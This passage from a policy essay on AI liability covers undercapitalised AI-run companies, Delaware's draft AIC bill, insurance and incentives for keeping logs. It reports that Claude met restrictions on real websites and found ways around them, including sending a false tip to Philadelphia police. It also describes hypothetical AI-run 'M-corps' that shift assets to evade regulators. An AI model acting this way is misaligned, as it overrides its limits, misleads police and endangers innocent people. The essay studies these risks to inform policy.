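Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, and liability can't fully deter such a defendant. The agent's own company can lose no more than its $1 million, so it treats a $10 million accident as a $1 million one. The company would need about $3.3 million before this check was worth buying.

Arbel and colleagues expect their A-corps to respond rationally to legal incentives such as liability. They may be right, but a perfectly rational company with only $1 million to lose would still leave out the safety check. Making the agent itself liable puts its assets at risk but doesn't ensure that it has enough of them to make the check worthwhile.

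Requiring every such company to hold more money helps less than you might expect. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) recommends a new model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with an efficient amount of care. The first difficulty is that AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many.

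Suppose an owner has $10 million and ten payroll agents, each of which needs its own check. If one company holds everything, any accident can cost the owner the full $10 million, and each check saves about $150,000. If ten companies hold one agent and $1 million each, an accident costs the owner only $1 million, and each check saves $15,000. Grouping a few agents doesn't solve this. In a company with three agents and $3 million, each check would save about $45,000, which is still less than it costs. In Zucca's model, too, companies with only a few units keep most of the shield.

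The second difficulty is that many of these companies will run on the same model, so one defect can make all of them fail together. If a hundred payroll companies with $1 million each fail this way and cause $1 billion in losses, their victims can collect only $100 million. Only the developer can fix the shared defect, but according to Zucca, developers bear just a small fraction of such harm under current rules.

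Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors, who bear the loss if borrowers don't repay. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. In the payroll example, a developer that kept 5% of the loss would save $7,500 by installing the check. The 5% rule has a different purpose, but 5% is far less than Zucca thinks a developer must bear before it will take care. In Zucca's model, the developer must bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its AI can't pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

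These conclusions are theoretical because there are hardly any AI companies to collect data on, but the remedies look sensible. Zucca would add up liability across companies under common control, which would remove the gain from splitting them. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would have to hold enough capital to pay for it.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may soon test these incentives in practice. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explains a proposal to let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of a new type of company. An AI agent called Luna already does something similar at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where it sets prices, manages stock and hires employees.

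The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new type of company called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have one owner and an AI manager, and could pursue any lawful business except banking. A committee would admit companies to a 30-month supervised trial. Officials could suspend an AIC or order it to dissolve, and every owner would have to be able to switch off its agent.

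Nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that it will probably be introduced next year.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue for it on the grounds that a legal form gives victims a definite target for damages and that AI businesses will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan. John Nay runs the company leading the partnership that is developing it, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. Corporate taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, roughly a third of its revenue, and TechSpot notes that Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs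 could generate.

The draft would make it much easier to show fault. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The agent must also keep a signed record of every action. A worker who lost wages to an AIC's agent wouldn't need to find a human with a guilty state of mind.

However, the draft also limits the owner's liability. An owner would not be liable merely because the company was its "instrumentality", or under the law of agency, so long as the company had adequate capital when it acted. Since an instrumentality is a tool, the draft would reject by statute the inference that supporters of tool framing rely on, that whoever uses a tool must answer for what it does. The owner would still be liable for its own misconduct, for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break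 the law, and for allowing business that it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

The incentive to buy the check would then depend mainly on how much capital counts as adequate. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum, but it also requires the company to have enough money for its particular business and assets that exceed its liabilities by at least that minimum. If officials accepted $1 million as adequate for a payroll AIC, the AIC wouldn't buy the check.

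One clause might change this, because it requires the owner to keep contributing whatever the company needs to remain adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the clause could make the owner cover most or all of a $10 million judgment, since the judgment would leave the company short of capital. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because under another section the company's debts are its own. Even on the literal reading, the owner could be a limited liability company with little money left after funding the AIC. If Delaware wants owners to be careful, it should say clearly that the duty to contribute covers harm to victims, and check that owners can afford it.

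The proposal also protects customers better than strangers. An AIC would have to tell customers in advance that it was part of a temporary test and that its owner had a liability shield. A business whose computers the agent entered by mistake would get no such notice and would learn of the AIC's limited capital only when it sued.

Critics have focused on the shield. TechSpot reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called it excessively generous. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that federal legislation could follow.

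### Companies that copy themselves

Delaware's draft partly protects against the splitting that worries Zucca. An AIC can't own another AIC, and an owner needs separate approval for each new kind of business it wants to test. A less cautious state or country could leave out both rules. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a paper by Hoel and Aguirre that describes what might follow.

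They imagine thousands of "machine corporations", or M-corps, registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. Human owners already hide behind shell companies, but they have to pay people to set up the companies, and those people may talk. Software could do this work cheaply and continuously.

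Hoel and Aguirre also worry about losing prison as a deterrent. An M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the managers of an ordinary company have to consider that one of them might be jailed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly points out that "you cannot put an AI system in jail", whereas responsibility for ordinary companies remains tied to identifiable humans, such as their directors.

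The laws against AI personhood in Idaho, Utah and elsewhere wouldn't prevent any of this, because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software. Zucca's remedy, adding up liability across companies under common control, is only a partial answer. It works when one human owns all the companies, but it is harder to apply if a thousand companies merely run similar agents that help one another. A court would have to decide which agents shared goals, and that is the counting problem Arbel and colleagues hoped companies would solve.

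Hoel and Aguirre suggest giving every company a human controller and, as Markovic reports, using international rules against money laundering to cut M-corps off from banks. The banking rules look more promising against foreign companies, because an M-corp that can't open an account will struggle to pay for computing power. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how far one country may restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from posing as the responsible human for money. They are warning about what the law would permit, not describing existing companies.

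### What insurers can and can't do

A law could require the agent's company to carry $10 million of insurance, so that victims would be paid even though the company has only $1 million. The company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily. Without the check, a premium that matched the risk would be $200,000 a year, while the company's own expected loss is only $20,000.

Whether the insurance also made the company more careful would depend on whether the insurer could verify its precautions. If the insurer can confirm that the check is in place, it can lower the premium by $150,000, and the company will spend $50,000 on the check to get the discount. If the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it must charge them the same, and the check saves the company nothing. Compulsory insurance without inspection would therefore compensate victims but might not make accidents less likely.

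Insurers have done this kind of inspection before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured at a time when explosions were common. An AI insurer could similarly test an agent before covering it, require limited access tokens and separate backups, and raise the premium after a near miss. Unlike a boiler, though, an agent can change overnight if its developer replaces the underlying model, so the insurer would need notice of each update and a quick way to test it.

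The bigger problem is that agents can fail together. An insurer that covers a thousand payroll agents without the check, each with an independent 2% risk, expects about twenty accidents a year and can set aside $200 million to pay for them. If all thousand run on one model and fail only through a shared defect, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. It might go bankrupt, and the victims would be no better off than without insurance.

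Regulators usually deal with this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. Zucca warns that such a rule can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. In the payroll example, once the check has reduced the chance of an accident to 0.5%, a company with no capital for accidents already meets the standard. A second check that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce expected harm by another $40,000, but the rule would give nobody a reason to buy it. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

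Insurance for users raises fewer difficulties. A small business could insure itself against the harm its agent does to others, much as it insures its van, and the insurer would know more than the business about which agents cause harm. If agents from one developer cost much more to insure, customers would notice, and the developer would have a reason to improve them even if no victim could sue it directly.

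### Why a company might not keep a log

Courts and insurers both need records of what an agent did. Yao would have courts divide liability between the user and the developer mainly on the evidence of the log of exchanges between the user and the agent, looking for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In the Davos case, for example, the log would show whether the agent asked Heyneman about the sponsorship before agreeing to it. If an agent had strayed from its task without checking with anyone, Yao would rely on strict product liability and on the rules about employees who stray from their employer's work.

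The same log can cost its owner money. Return to the developer that is strictly liable for the whole loss but traceable in only 30% of cases, and suppose that keeping detailed logs would raise this to 60%. The figures are expected costs for a year:

| | Without the check | With the check | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs | $60,000 | $65,000 | No check, at $60,000 |
| Detailed logs | $120,000 | $80,000 | The check, at $80,000 |

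Keeping logs would lead the developer to buy the check and would spare the workers $150,000 of expected harm. But the developer is $20,000 better off with neither the logs nor the check, even if storing the logs costs nothing. It might still keep logs to improve its product or reassure its customers. If it doesn't, a guaranteed penalty of more than $20,000 a year for having no logs would lead it to keep them.

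Negligence rules give careful companies more reason to keep logs. A developer that installed the check can use its records to prove that it did so, and a payroll company can show that it followed the developer's instructions. A careless company still gains from having no records, unless the court presumes that they would have counted against it. The European Union's new product liability rules contain a similar presumption for manufacturers that refuse to disclose evidence. Such a presumption works only if the law specifies which records a company must keep, because otherwise a company that kept none can truthfully answer that it has nothing to disclose.

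Records are also less useful if the public cannot see them. Delaware's draft would make owners keep an AIC's records for two years after the test and show them to officials on request, but the officials' copies would not be public records. Confidentiality might encourage owners to be candid with the state. However, it would make it harder for other companies, and for people deciding whether to deal with an AIC, to learn from its failures.

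Logs only help if someone reads them, and liability can also discourage companies from reading them. Recklessness and knowledge both depend on what someone at the company was aware of, so a company that searches its logs for misconduct creates evidence against itself if it then responds badly. Laws that hold a company responsible for what it should have known reduce this advantage of ignorance but don't remove it, because a regulator who never hears of an incident won't ask what the company should have known about it.

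### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic searched for unintended actions by Claude and published what it found on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that, while the company was testing and using Claude, the model had taken such actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and found a way around it when it should have stopped.

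In one of the incidents, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

Liability for damages would have given Anthropic almost no reason to prevent, find or disclose this incident, because a tip that goes into spam causes little measurable loss. But an agent that can invent evidence about a murder could next time send detectives to an innocent person's house. In the payroll example, the equivalent would be an agent that prepares payments to the wrong accounts and fails to send them only because the bank's website is down. No wages would be lost, so nobody could sue for them, but the developer would have learned that it needs the check.

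Publishing the report had drawbacks that silence would have avoided. The police complained publicly, and five days after the report came out, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas about recent safety incidents, though the report may have had nothing to do with them. Still, another company's lawyers could take those events as a reason to advise against searching old logs too thoroughly. Publishing also let Anthropic describe the incidents in its own words, call their impact minimal, and announce that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension reduced the amount of risky activity, and most liability rules do less to encourage that than to encourage care.

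The police complaint concerned a delay in both detecting and reporting, and a rule to prevent this has to deal with each separately. If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can postpone it by not looking. If the deadline starts when the incident happens, a company that searches old logs and finds an incident from last spring is already late, and may prefer to keep quiet. A better rule would require companies to monitor their agents, penalize those that don't, and start the reporting deadline at discovery.

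Regulators could encourage reporting by reducing penalties, as American aviation does. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The regulator gives up some fines but learns about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. A similar rule for AI companies could waive the fine for an incident that a company reports promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It should also require the company to tell whoever its agent affected, since detectives who receive a false tip from an AI, for example, have no reason to discount it until somebody tells them where it came from.
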